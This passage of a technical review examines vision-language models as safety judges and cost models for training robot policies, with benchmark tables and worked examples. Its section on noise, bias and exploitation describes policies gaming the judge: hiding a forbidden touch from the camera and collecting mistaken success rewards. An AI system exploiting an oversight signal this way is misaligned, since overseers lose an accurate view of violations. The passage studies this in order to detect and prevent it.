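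Tayal and Nambi also tested the same critic on TurtleBot-Nav as an ordinary penalty, without the switching rule. Success was 33% and cost was 7.80. SafeVLA had almost the same success rate but a cost of 14.6. The critic therefore seems to account for most of the reduction in cost, and the switching rule for most of the increase in success.

Splitting safety into five questions may matter less than the design suggests. A two-billion-parameter judge gave all five questions the same score on any given frame, so the rubric acted as a single rating. The policy trained on its labels still reached 56% success at a cost of 7.59, compared with 54% and 6.90 for the policy trained on the larger judge's labels. The larger judge had a clearer advantage under changed lighting, where its policy's cost was 5.70, compared with 7.60 for the smaller judge's policy.

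### What one image hides

A VLM can't answer some questions from a single frame. For the household robot, one of the five questions is whether the robot hit an object it had seen earlier but could no longer see. The VLM receives only the current view, so it has to guess. The yes/no prompt from Tabbara and colleagues counts a displaced bottle as a failure, but an image of an upright bottle doesn't show where it stood before.

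Depth is another difficulty. In one failed episode, the arm and an obstacle overlapped in the outside view, which didn't show whether they were touching or one was behind the other. The wrist camera didn't resolve this because it shows little of the arm. For the liquids rule, a side view of an opaque mug doesn't show whether the mug is full. The robot would need to look inside, weigh it, or remember someone filling it.

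Qu and colleagues add some of the missing information. They supply the car's speed as text, and their prompt sets the score to 0.05 if something less than 2 metres away blocks the view. For hazards outside the camera's view, they use a risk signal from the simulator. When that signal is high, they cap the safety score:

final score = min(VLM score, cap).

This prevents some overconfident labels, but it also means that the semantic score depends partly on a measured one.

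Showing the VLM several frames gives it a chance to see motion, but it also brings back the problem of copied labels on a smaller scale, since a "failure" label for a ten-frame window doesn't indicate which frame contains the failure. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* tested three VLMs on 34,912 frames from mobile robots, with histories of 2 to 32 frames. Some tests added laser distance readings and the robot's estimate of its own motion, which could improve classification. The effect of a longer history depended on the model. The model that best classified the current situation did not always give the earliest useful warning.

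## How often the judges are right, and what they respond to

A judge can miss a violation or raise a false alarm, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often it makes each error. Even if a judge's score drops before most crashes, the judge may be responding to something that tends to precede crashes but doesn't cause them. A policy could then raise the score without becoming safer.

### Eleven models and 500 frames

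Tabbara and colleagues asked eleven VLMs their yes/no question about 500 frames, 250 of which were failures. The frames came from simulated runs in which a VLA moved groceries and bowls around a table. The table also held a milk carton, a wine bottle and a book, and the VLA was supposed to avoid one or two of these. The correct answers came from simulator logs.

| Model | Failures caught | Safe frames labelled safe |
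|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.0% | 74.8% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% |
| Cosmos v3 Nano | 9.2% | 98.0% |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 1.6% | 100% |
| Cosmos v2-8b | 1.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% |
| Cosmos v3 Super | 0% | 100% |

The last five models labelled nearly every frame safe, which still gave them an overall accuracy of about 50%. RoboBrain2.0 caught the most failures but also raised a false alarm on almost two-thirds of the safe frames. Even Gemini Robotics-ER, Google's model for robotics, missed more than 40% of failures.

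ShieldVLA scores frames with Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that caught none. The two results are compatible because ShieldVLA uses the model only to rank frames, then sets the boundary by calibration.

The correct answers were slightly narrower than the prompt because they counted only contact or toppling at that moment, not a bottle that the robot had pushed aside earlier. This could explain some of the false alarms but not the misses. Weak perception probably explains more of the errors. When asked which object was closest to the gripper, Gemini Robotics-ER was right 73% of the time and GPT-5.5 52%.

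Comparing two images was no easier. GPT-5.5 picked the safer one in 65.2% of 500 pairs and Gemini Robotics-ER in 57.8%. Five models scored exactly 50%, about what a model would get by always choosing the first image.

Short videos did not help either. On 276 ten-frame windows, Gemini Robotics-ER caught 37.6% of failures and GPT-5.5 caught 36.0%. The best model was right about 55% of the windows. Labelling every window a failure would have been right for 68% of them, because the published rates imply that about 189 contained a failure.

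### When violations are rare

Half the frames in that test were failures, but a reasonably good policy breaks its rule much less often. If violations occurred in 1% of frames and Gemini Robotics-ER's rates still applied, then in 10,000 frames the judge would flag 56 of the 100 violations and 475 of the 9,900 safe frames. Only about one alarm in ten would be real, and the measured violation rate would be 5.3% rather than 1%.

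A policy that never broke the rule would still have a measured violation rate of 4.8%, so it could meet a lower limit only by learning to avoid the frames that cause false alarms.

In principle, simple algebra can correct the measured rate. Let p be the true violation rate, s the share of violations that the judge catches, and f the share of safe frames that it flags. The measured rate is

q = s p + f (1 − p),

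which gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Here (0.0532 − 0.048) / (0.564 − 0.048) gives back 0.01.

When violations are rare, the estimated violation rate depends heavily on f, the false-alarm rate. The 4.8% comes from 12 false alarms in 250 frames. If the judge had raised 10, f would be 4.0% and the formula would give a true violation rate of 2.5%, while 14 false alarms would make the estimate negative.

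A larger test set would fix that problem, but training creates another. The formula relies on s and f staying the same, and both are averages over the test frames. Suppose the judge detects 90% of toppled bottles and 20% of light touches, and the original violations are split evenly between the two, so s is 55%. Training on the judge's cost removes most of the topplings, because those are what the judge mainly penalises. If the policy still breaks the rule in 1% of frames, but now only with light touches, s falls to 20%. The measured rate is then 4.95%, and the formula, still using 55%, gives a corrected rate of 0.3% instead of 1%. Keeping the correction valid requires labelling new frames from the current policy, and at a 1% violation rate it takes about 10,000 frames to find 100 violations.

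Unsafe frames can be rare in recordings of real robots. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, 4.06% of all frames were unsafe, and in one of the three datasets only 1.25% were. None of the three open VLMs, each with seven to eight billion parameters, caught more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames in any of 96 configurations. The best overall accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 71.6% for labelling every frame safe.

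Those figures slightly understate the models' performance. The prompt did not give the distances that defined the labels, and the models could also answer "potentially unsafe", which would still be a useful warning. When also given motion and laser readings, the best model recognised half of the potentially unsafe frames.

### Collisions and distance to people

*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) introduces TouchSafeBench, a test of whether VLMs can tell when a robot hits something. Its clips come from 2,940 simulated episodes in which a four-legged robot shares a home with a person, and each clip shows three moments. In one task, the judge decides whether the robot is safe, has hit its surroundings or has hit the person. In the other, it predicts collisions that will happen within about a second. Each task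 has 450 clips, divided equally among the three answers, so guessing would score 33%.

The table shows the results when the judge received colour images from all four cameras, two of which were mounted on neither the robot nor the person. A near miss is a clip in which the robot and the person come close but do not touch.

| Judge | Current state correct | Prediction correct | Near misses flagged as danger |
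|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 51% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 51% | 70% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 48% | 41% | 34% |
| Human expert | 75% | 76% | 22% |

The human's score suggests that the task is hard but the images contain more information than the models use. That score comes from one person, who labelled a third of the clips in this condition. The three VLMs are several months old, and newer ones may do better.

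Collisions with furniture and walls were the hardest to recognise. Averaged over all models and inputs, the judges identified 21% of them, compared with 39% of collisions with the person. In some clips, a wall filled the gripper camera's view, but the model's explanation was that this didn't matter because the robot's body was further back. When the robot was about to hit furniture, about half of the wrong answers were that it would hit the person. This is a serious weakness for rules about objects, such as one that protects a vase.

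Adding depth images, which record distances directly, did not reliably help. An overhead map of both paths reduced false alarms on near misses to between 6% and 34%, but it made the models worse at recognising collisions that had already happened.

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on recordings of a real robot moving among people, using motion capture to measure the true distances. The model had to judge whether the robot was within a metre of the person wearing the camera, and it was right in 52% of 50 clips, no better than chance. In 49 of the 50, its answer followed correctly from its own distance estimate, but those estimates had a correlation of only 0.24 with the true distances, so almost all its errors came from misjudging distance. Where a robot has a laser scanner or depth camera, it therefore makes sense to measure distance with that sensor and use the VLM to identify the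 object.

A second study of distance to people used smaller models. *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?* (Rudas and Kuzmenko, 2026) sorted 1,243 images from a mobile robot into four levels of danger and tested three open models with two to four billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, all three scored slightly below random guessing on an overall measure. Qwen2.5-VL identified 40% of the high-danger images on average, while the other two identified less than 3%. With one combination of prompt and fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL identified 79%, but many of its high-danger labels were wrong.

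The models also had to draw a box around the person. Rudas and Kuzmenko found that the boxes matched the person's true position about equally well whether the danger level was right or wrong (average overlap scores of 0.20 and 0.22). A correct danger level therefore didn't indicate that the model had located the person who posed the risk. Because the study's danger levels were assigned by eye, some disagreement over the middle levels is inevitable, but this doesn't explain the models' misses at the highest level.

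*EgoSafetyBench* (2026) tests VLMs as safety guards on 1,200 scenarios filmed from a robot's viewpoint and reports that misleading visual cues can sway their judgments. None of these tests identifies which image features a judge relies on. A CLIP score is easier to examine because it comes from a fixed list of captions that researchers can change one at a time.

### What the CLIP score tracked

*It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, October 2026) audits the CLIP score that the pair had earlier used in training. It examines the margin between the two caption averages, u_safe − u_danger, and the confidence κ, which grows with the size of that margin. From the driver's view in the racing simulator, the margin was positive on 99% of frames, so a fall in κ should mean that the car is in more danger.

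A policy trained on the score might learn to change it, so Tetteh and Fleming collected 180 episodes from three policies that had never received it. These episodes included 130 collisions that each followed at least 20 steps without contact. About 20 steps before a collision, κ was already 0.16 lower than at comparison moments from the same episode, and it stayed at roughly that level as the car approached.

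Cars are usually near a barrier before they hit it, so κ might have been responding to distance. The paper tests this by matching each frame before a collision with collision-free frames in which the nearest hazard was at a similar distance and, in some versions, in a similar direction or a similar time away. The drop was still between 0.13 and 0.15, so κ carries some information about coming collisions beyond how close the hazard is.

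That information does not seem to come from seeing the hazard. A hazard detector should respond most when the hazard is near, but the margin dropped by 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was far and by 0.34 when it was near. The 0.34 drop is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the audit did not formally test the difference between the two drops.

Rewriting the captions gave a clearer answer. The table shows how the frames' similarity to each set of captions changed before a collision.

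| Captions | Example | Change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The racecar is centered on the track | −0.53 |
| Safe, negated | The racecar is not centered on the track | −0.51 |
| Absurd | The racecar is made of cheese | −0.36 (uncertain) |
| Danger | The racecar is about to crash | −0.23 (uncertain) |
| Unrelated | A bowl of fruit on a table | +0.44 |

Negating the safe captions reversed their meaning but hardly changed the result, which depended on the scene they described. All eight original captions describe a car on a racetrack. A car that is about to crash is often no longer pointing along the track, so its camera shows less of it. The frame then matches all the captions less closely, even if no barrier is in view.

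Two further results fit this explanation. Among the original captions, similarity fell most for those that mention the car's position on the track, and showed no clear change for the two that mention a collision but not the track. A score that averaged all eight captions, without separating safe from danger, kept 73% of the effect. Separating them does add something, since the original grouping ranked third among the 70 ways to divide the captions into two sets of four.

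The captions were also too similar. In this version of CLIP, the average cosine similarity between a safe caption and a danger caption was 0.883, the same as between two safe captions. The safe and danger averages therefore tended to move together, which helps explain why the danger score did not rise before a collision.

Tetteh and Fleming then replaced the captions with two labels that are further apart, "safe driving conditions" and "driving danger or imminent collision", and the danger score rose by 0.39 standard deviations before a collision. It rose by 0.84 when they kept the original captions but used a larger version of CLIP, which separates them better. Better wording or a better encoder can therefore make the score rise before a collision. It is still unknown whether the score then responds to the hazard, because the tests with negated captions and distant hazards used only the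 smaller encoder.

### Four cameras and a constant

The simulator could show the same moment from four cameras. With ten policies, the drop in κ before a collision was clear only from the driver's position, where it was 0.45 standard deviations. The drop was 0.14 from a camera following the car and less than 0.1 from two overhead cameras.

Tetteh and Fleming predicted the same pattern in two other environments and were wrong in both. In one, only the overhead cameras showed the drop, and in the other, three of the four cameras did. They suspected that flat hazards on the floor are hard to see from a low camera, so they made the hazards 60 centimetres tall instead of 2, without changing the robot's movements. This did not clearly shift the advantage towards the low camera. Anyone using such a score would have to test it again for each environment and camera position.

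The last experiment tested whether κ helps a policy during training. In a driving simulator, κ scaled a bonus added to the reward. One control fixed κ at 0.85, its average value, and another replayed κ values from a different episode.

| Value of κ in training | Training runs | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|
| No VLM bonus | 10 | 28.1% |
| From the current frame | 10 | 19.2% |
| Fixed at 0.85 | 15 | 17.6% |
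| From a different episode | 15 | 21.0% |

The constant did at least as well as the real score, κ, with no detectable difference between the two. The constant's improvement over no bonus was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but it was smaller than the experiment could reliably detect, so its true size is uncertain.

In Tetteh and Fleming's earlier design, the bonus also included the safe score. If it did here too, the control shows only that κ did not need to depend on the current frame, and the safe score might still have contributed. A simpler possibility is that any steady bonus encourages the car to keep driving, if a crash ends both the episode and the bonus. In either case, a lower crash rate does not show that a VLM score reflects danger.

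### Noise, bias and exploitation

Random error varies from one query to the next. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the same 120 clips three times, pairs of runs disagreed on about one clip in ten. Random error makes a cost noisier, but the policy can't learn to exploit it.

Repeating the query does not remove systematic bias. In each of three runs, GPT-5.5 labelled 67 to 69 of those clips as collisions with a person, although the correct number was about 40. Taking the majority answer of the three runs gave 44.2% accuracy, no better than the 45.3% average of single runs. The largest gain from changing the prompt was 3.3 percentage points, which could be chance.

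Wording can also bias a judge's scores. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines this problem in models that score robots' progress on tasks. If a judge scores the same movement differently for "keep the cup away from the laptop" and "don't bring the cup near the laptop", the robot's behaviour will depend on which sentence the user chose.

A policy can learn to exploit a bias. Suppose a robot can reach past a wine bottle in three ways, the rule forbids touching the bottle, and λ is 5.

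| Route | Reward | Chance that the judge flags it | Reward − 5 × judged cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touches the bottle in full view | 10 | 90% | 5.5 |
| Touches it while the arm blocks the camera | 9.5 | 10% | 9.0 |
| Goes around it | 7 | 5% | 6.75 |

Training favours the hidden touch, so the robot touches the bottle on every run. Because the judged cost is only 0.1, the robot would appear to meet a budget of 0.1, and λ would stop rising. The detour becomes the best route only when λ exceeds 50.

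A policy can move a robot arm out of a camera's view without any notion of deception. In Tabbara and colleagues' block-stacking tests, the safety filter sometimes did this with the outside camera, even though it had learned from simulator distances and hiding the arm gave it no advantage.

Direct evidence that robot policies exploit a judge's errors comes from judges of task success. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy on a nut-assembly task with a VLM's yes-or-no verdicts as the only reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The VLM often reported success too early, and the policy learned to collect those mistaken rewards.

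*RoboReward* (2026) found the same kind of error in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The model gave full marks to a run that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it, and two out of five to a run in which the robot successfully opened a drawer.

When a judge's scores serve as a safety cost, the policy benefits from missed violations instead of false reports of success. Missed violations were the more common error for ten of the eleven models that Tabbara and colleagues tested, so a policy would have many to exploit. Exploitation doesn't always cancel out the benefit of such training, since ShieldVLA learned from a VLM's scores and still reduced the violations that the simulator counted.

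An engineer can detect exploitation by comparing the judged cost with a measured cost on new episodes throughout training. Random error makes the gap between them fluctuate, and a stable bias keeps it roughly constant. If the judged cost keeps falling while the measured cost stays level or rises, the policy is probably learning to satisfy the judge instead of the rule. In the wine bottle example, a contact sensor on the arm would be enough to reveal the exploitation.

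## Training a fast cost model from slow judgments

A judge like Tayal and Nambi's, which takes about half a second per frame, is too slow for an arm that receives a command every 50 milliseconds. In Tabbara and colleagues' tests, each command can move the gripper up to 5 centimetres, so it could travel half a metre before the judge processed one frame.

The usual remedy is distillation, in which a slow model labels examples in advance and a small network learns to predict the labels. The trained network is the cost model, which quickly predicts a cost or a safety margin. Tabbara and colleagues' cost model runs in less than half a millisecond. Its inputs are features from the VLM inside a VLA, which take another 42 milliseconds to compute, so the whole check just fits into 50 milliseconds. That VLM is much faster than a judge because it processes the images once and writes no text.

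### From recordings to a cost model

The engineer first collects recordings of the robot acting, which must include failures. For a rule against spilling sweets from an open bag, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs on a real robot arm. The arm moved at random in 1,000 runs, grasped the bag without a spill in 150, and picked up the bag and spilled some sweets in the other 150.

Next, the judge labels a sample of frames. Computing time is probably not the main obstacle. Tabbara and colleagues' camera-based training collects about 500,000 steps. At half a second per step, a judge could label all of them in about 70 GPU-hours, compared with the three to five days that training a single filter already takes on one GPU.

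A small network then learns to turn image features into a margin h. Nakamura and colleagues use the loss

max(0, δ − h) for a safe frame and max(0, δ + h) for an unsafe one,

averaged separately over the safe and the unsafe frames. With δ = 1, a margin of 0.3 costs 0.7 if the frame is safe and 1.3 if it is unsafe. Training therefore pushes safe frames above +1 and unsafe frames below −1.

The engineer should test the network first on whole episodes it has not seen, because neighbouring frames of one episode are almost identical, and then on new objects and lighting. The engineer can also use held-out failures to set the threshold for refusing an action, a method called conformal calibration. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses this method to limit how often a filter accepts a hazardous action. Suppose the limit is 5%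 and the engineer has 99 held-out hazards. The filter gives each one a danger score, and the fifth-lowest score becomes the threshold. A new hazard from the same distribution then has at most a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold and being accepted.

The last step is to repeat the labelling as the policy changes, because a new policy reaches new states. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and Man, 2025) found that networks trained only on a safety policy's data misjudge the actions of the task policy, which a filter has to check. The calibration also has to be repeated on new hazards, since its 5% limit no longer applies once the distribution has changed.

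### What the features leave out

Calibration limits missed hazards but not false alarms. If the image features are the same for a full cup and an empty one, no classifier using those features can tell them apart, so a filter that rarely accepts a hazard will refuse the empty cup too.

Mootz and colleagues group similar features and actions into cells, then measure the overlap, which is the share of safe examples whose cell also contains a hazard. If 30 of 100 safe examples show an empty cup and share cells with hazardous examples that show a full one, the overlap is 30%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least those 30 safe examples to catch every recorded hazard.

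One study compared three ways of using safety labels in a simulated navigation task. The first trains a classifier on the features of an existing world model, a network that predicts the result of an action in a compressed form called a latent. The second trains the world model itself on the labels, as *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) also does. The third trains a separate encoder on the labels alone. With the same limit on missed hazards, the separate encoder had the lowest overlap, refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. It can't recover anything the camera didn't record, such as the contents of an opaque mug.

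### Three quantities to predict

A cost model can predict whether the robot is breaking the rule now, how much cost it will incur in the future, or the lowest safety margin it will reach. A model that predicts only current violations is the easiest to train but gives no advance warning.

For the worst margin, the network is a critic, Q(s, a), which estimates the worst-case value V for taking action a in state s. Its training target is

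y = (1 − γ) h(s_t) + γ min{h(s_t), max over a of Q(s_(t+1), a)}.

The minimum carries a future violation back to earlier steps. The other term adds a little of the present margin, so that repeated updates converge to a single answer.

Suppose a cup approaches a laptop with margins of 6, 3, 1 and −4 centimetres on successive steps, and γ is 0.9. From 3 centimetres onwards the cup is moving too fast for any action to change the outcome. If the cup goes no further over the laptop, the last target is −4, and the earlier ones follow by working backwards:

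- at 1 cm: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5
- at 3 cm: 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−3.5) = −2.85
- at 6 cm: 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × (−2.85) = −1.97

The table compares the three quantities, with the cost equal to the depth of the violation and the episode ending there.

| Margin now | Cost now | Total future cost | Worst-margin target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cm | 0 | 2.9 | −2.0 |
| 3 cm | 0 | 3.2 | −2.9 |
| 1 cm | 0 | 3.6 | −3.5 |
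| −4 cm | 4 | 4.0 | −4.0 |

At 6 centimetres, the target of −2.0 applies only to carrying on. If braking leads to a state whose best value is 4, the target for braking is 0.6 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.2. Three steps before the violation, while the robot can still avoid it, the critic therefore rejects carrying on and accepts braking.

Predicting total future cost also gives early warning, but the prediction normally assumes that the robot will keep following its current policy, so it goes out of date when the policy changes. The worst-margin target assumes that the robot will act as safely as possible after the next action, whatever the task policy would do.

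How early the warning comes depends on γ. With γ at 0.5, the targets at 1 and 3 centimetres would be −1.5 and 0.75, so the warning would come only one step before the violation. Tabbara and colleagues start training with γ at 0.5 and apparently raise it to 0.99.

### Latent safety filters

Nakamura and colleagues train the worst-margin critic inside a world model, so the robot doesn't have to cause new failures while the critic learns. In one simulated task, an arm lifts a green block from between two red ones. The arm may touch the red blocks but not topple them. In a recorded failure, the critic responded at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier for present violations responded only at step 28, when they had fallen.

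They also trained a critic to predict the discounted risk of a future violation, which is closely related to total future cost. The critic used the same world model and classifier. The table shows results from 50 runs per filter.

| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Future risk, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Future risk, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
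| Worst margin | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The difference between 28% and 20% is only four runs. The result for the stricter risk threshold is more informative, because that threshold prevented few additional violations and stopped most runs from finishing.

The labels for this task came from the simulator, which reported the angle of each block. For the bag of sweets, people labelled the frames by hand. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that a VLM could do this job, but they didn't test one.

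On the real arm, the filter ran 15 times per second. One policy had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it often lifted the open bag by the wrong end. The filter reduced its spills from 11 of 15 runs to 4, and three of those four lost a single sweet. A well-trained policy spilled a sweet in one of 15 runs, with or without the filter.

The same filter worked with bags of a different colour and on a black tablecloth, but it did not prevent spills from some stiffer bags of another brand. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar while the world model predicted their movement wrongly. Better failure labels would not correct that kind of error, which is the subject of *When World Models Lie* (2026).

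### One filter that reads the rule

A latent safety filter of this kind enforces one fixed rule. Tabbara and colleagues instead feed the VLM the text of the rule along with the camera images and the gripper's position, orientation and opening, so the critic can give the same scene different values under "avoid the milk box" and "avoid the wine bottle". When the critic rejects a proposed action, the filter samples up to 200 alternatives and chooses the passing one closest to the original.

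In Safe Grab, the arm moves a block to a goal while avoiding one or two named objects. In Safe Wipe, the arm wipes dirt off a table under the same kind of rule, and success is the share of dirt removed. Tabbara and colleagues compared their shared filter with separate filters, each trained for one rule. The table shows results with camera images in 50 scenes. An intervention is a time step at which the filter replaced the proposed action.

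| Task and filter | Collision rate | Success | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab, no filter | 76% | 100% | – |
| Safe Grab, separate filters | 56% | 54% | 19% |
| Safe Grab, shared filter | 46% | 40% | 18% |
| Safe Wipe, no filter | 84% | 62% | – |
| Safe Wipe, separate filters | 58% | 6% | 18% |
| Safe Wipe, shared filter | 72% | 6% | 13% |

The shared filter collided in only five fewer scenes in Safe Grab, and in more scenes in Safe Wipe. Neither approach was safe, and in Safe Wipe both almost stopped the task. Poor vision explains only some of the collisions. With exact object positions from the simulator, the shared filter still collided in 46% of Safe Grab scenes and 48% of Safe Wipe scenes. When two forbidden objects stood close together, it sometimes steered away from one and into the other.

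In the block-stacking task, the rule specifies which block to grasp next, but the task controller always reaches for the nearest one. Without a filter, the controller never grasped the blocks in the right order.

| Task and filter | Correct order | Complete stack | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three blocks, separate filters | 74% | 34% | 40% |
| Three blocks, shared filter | 80% | 52% | 32% |
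| Four blocks, separate filters | 50% | 2% | 72% |
| Four blocks, shared filter | 64% | 0% | 69% |

These results came from a version of the filter that took about 220 milliseconds per step, with the simulator paused while it ran. The 43-millisecond version skips the search for a nearby action and uses the safety policy's action directly. It had similar collision rates (44% in Safe Grab and 66% in Safe Wipe) but completed only 33% of three-block stacks.

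Tabbara and colleagues tested whether the filter's behaviour depended on the rule's wording by sending the arm towards an object the rule named and, in a separate run, towards one it didn't. A filter that applies the rule correctly should prevent contact only with the named object.

| Task and objects | Touched the named object | Touched the other object |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab, familiar | 26% | 74% |
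| Safe Grab, unseen | 52% | 60% |
| Safe Wipe, familiar | 38% | 56% |
| Safe Wipe, unseen | 56% | 70% |

In Safe Grab, the gap between the columns shrank from 48 percentage points to 8 when the test used objects absent from the filter's training. A gap of 8 points could easily be due to chance in a test of this size. In Safe Wipe, the gap started small and changed little, from 18 points to 14.

With new colours, the stacking order was correct in 82% of three-block scenes but only 44% of four-block scenes. A filter could choose correctly in the three-block test without using the rule, because the arm chooses between two blocks and the nearer one is always wrong at the start. The filter doesn't seem to rely on position alone, though, because its score fell to 62% when the two objects had the same colour and differed only in shape.

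Tabbara and colleagues used distances provided by the simulator for all their training labels because the judges in their eleven-model test were too unreliable. Their experiments show that one critic can learn several rules from text, but they do not show that a critic can be distilled from a judge.

### A rule given as a picture

A user can also show the robot what to avoid. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, train a filter that takes an image of the unwanted outcome, such as sweets lying in a particular part of a table. The margin is

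h = −cos(z, z_c),

where z and z_c are embeddings of the current scene and the user's image. If the threshold is −0.8, any scene with a similarity of 0.8 or more counts as a failure. During training, the system treats random images from its recordings as forbidden outcomes, so the filter learns to avoid many different ones.

An image alone doesn't show which similarities matter to a rule. Two photographs of a table can look alike because of the lighting, even though the rule is about where the sweets are. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train a small network to make similarity depend on position. The training labels came from the robot's coordinates in a driving simulation and from the objects' pixel coordinates on a real arm. The driving filter classified 48% of unsafe states as safe without this network and 8% with it.

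The complete filter kept the simulated car safe for 92% of 250 starting points, about the same as the 91% for a filter trained for one fixed region. On the real arm, *AnySafe* kept swept objects far enough from the forbidden region in more than 98% of recorded states.

Calibration lets a user change the size of the forbidden region without retraining the filter. When the labels defined "too close" as 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's average closest approach was 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres, respectively. This would suit a vague word like "near". However, *AnySafe* was designed only for forbidden images that appear in the world model's training data, so a user can't add a new hazard just by photographing it.

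### Predicted costs inside a video world model

*SafeDojo* (2026) uses a cost model to train a VLA rather than to filter its actions. A video world model with 14 billion parameters predicts the results of the VLA's actions. A safety network with one million parameters takes the world model's current latent and the next eight proposed actions, and predicts the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The cost of an imagined run is the average of its 16 highest probabilities, and a Lagrange multiplier keeps that cost near a budget of 0.2.

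The labels came from contact logs in a simulator. For each group of four tasks, the training data contained 750 runs with collisions and 750 without. On held-out data, the safety network ranked a contact step above a safe one 91% to 97% of the time.

With obstacles near the target, the trained VLA completed 53% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45% for SafeVLA. With obstacles further along the path, which neither had trained on, both scored about 50%. On real arms, *SafeDojo* safely completed 70% of 50 trials and SafeVLA completed 36%, although *SafeDojo* used no recordings of real collisions. In a separate test on one simulated task, removing the safety network reduced the rate of safe completion from 48% to 38%.

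Collisions can be common even when the predicted cost is low. If contact is certain in three steps of a run and there is no risk elsewhere, the run's cost is 3/16, or 0.19, which is within the budget. In one simulated task, the predicted cost averaged 0.10 while 28% of test episodes included a collision. The labels also record only whether contact occurred, so the network can't distinguish a light touch from a hard blow.

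### Which errors the cost model learns

None of these cost models learned from a VLM's judgments.

| System | Source of the safety labels |
|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues, simulated arm | Block angles from the simulator |
| Nakamura and colleagues, real arm | People |
| Tabbara and colleagues | Distances from the simulator |
| Agrawal and colleagues, simulated car | Positions from the simulator |
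| Agrawal and colleagues, real arm | Objects' pixel coordinates |
| *SafeDojo* | Contact logs from the simulator |

If a judge supplies the labels, the effect of wrong labels would depend on whether they follow a pattern. In the eleven-model test, Gemini Robotics-ER labelled 56% of failures and 5% of safe frames as failures. If its errors were random and the features clearly separated failures from safe frames, a cost model trained on enough examples would predict a failure probability of about 0.56 for every failure and 0.05 for every safe frame. A threshold between the two would separate every failure from every safe frame, so the cost model would be more accurate than the judge.

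The threshold at which the cost model flags a failure has to suit the judge that labelled its training data. Qwen3-VL-32B labelled 33% of failures and 5% of safe frames as failures. If its errors were random, a cost model trained on its labels would output about 0.33 for failures and 0.05 for safe frames. A threshold of 0.5 would then classify every frame as safe, but a threshold of 0.2 would separate the two groups.

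If the judge recognises toppled bottles but always misses light touches, the cost model will learn that light touches are safe. More labels from the same judge would reinforce the mistake, and no threshold would correct it. Calibration has the same weakness, because a 5% limit on missed failures would cover only the kinds of failure the judge can recognise.

The available evidence suggests many errors follow a pattern. Most of the eleven models erred mainly by missing failures, and Wang and colleagues found that repeating the query did not make GPT-5.5 more accurate. A cost model averages over many similar images, so it might remove errors that repeated queries about one image can't, such as those caused by an unusual background.

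Direct evidence is scarce. ShieldVLA comes closest, since its critic learned from calibrated VLM scores and, in one simple simulation, did nearly as well as a critic trained on exact distances. A clearer test would train two identical cost models on the same frames, one with a judge's labels and one with the simulator's, and compare them on the kinds of failure the judge tends to miss. Tabbara and colleagues' 5,000 recorded runs include the simulator data this test needs.

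## Putting semantic and measured costs in one training objective

A robot in training usually has some measured costs already, and a judge or a cost model can add a semantic one. How the training objective combines the two kinds determines whether a policy can offset more violations of one kind with fewer of the other.

In the table, J_m and J_s are the expected total measured and semantic costs per episode, d_m and d_s are their budgets, and h_m and h_s are their safety margins.

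| Method | Training objective | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Keep w_m J_m + w_s J_s within one budget, using one multiplier | A low cost of one kind can offset a high cost of the other |
| Separate budgets | Keep J_m ≤ d_m and J_s ≤ d_s, with a multiplier for each | The semantic budget has to allow for false alarms |
| Smaller margin | Use min(h_m, h_s) as the only margin | A false alarm from either source counts as a violation |
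| Reward shaping | Add the semantic score to the reward and limit only J_m | Semantic violations have no limit |
| Multiplier term | Add the average semantic score to the update of the measured cost's multiplier | Averaging removes the timing of the danger |

The standard way to write a CMDP with several constraints is to give each one its own budget. In Kushwaha and colleagues' description, each constraint also has its own multiplier, which training adjusts according to that constraint's violations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that must avoid collisions at every moment but needs a battery reserve only over the whole mission, and argues that a single reward cannot cleanly express both.

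### A violation hidden in a sum

Suppose a robot arm delivers cups of water across a table that holds a laptop and some books. The measured cost is the number of time steps in which the arm touches the books, and the semantic cost is the number in which the cup is above the laptop. The designer accepts averages of 6 steps touching the books and 1 step above the laptop per delivery. If the two costs are added with equal weight, the budget for their sum is 7 steps per delivery.

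| Route | Reward | Steps touching books | Steps above laptop | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
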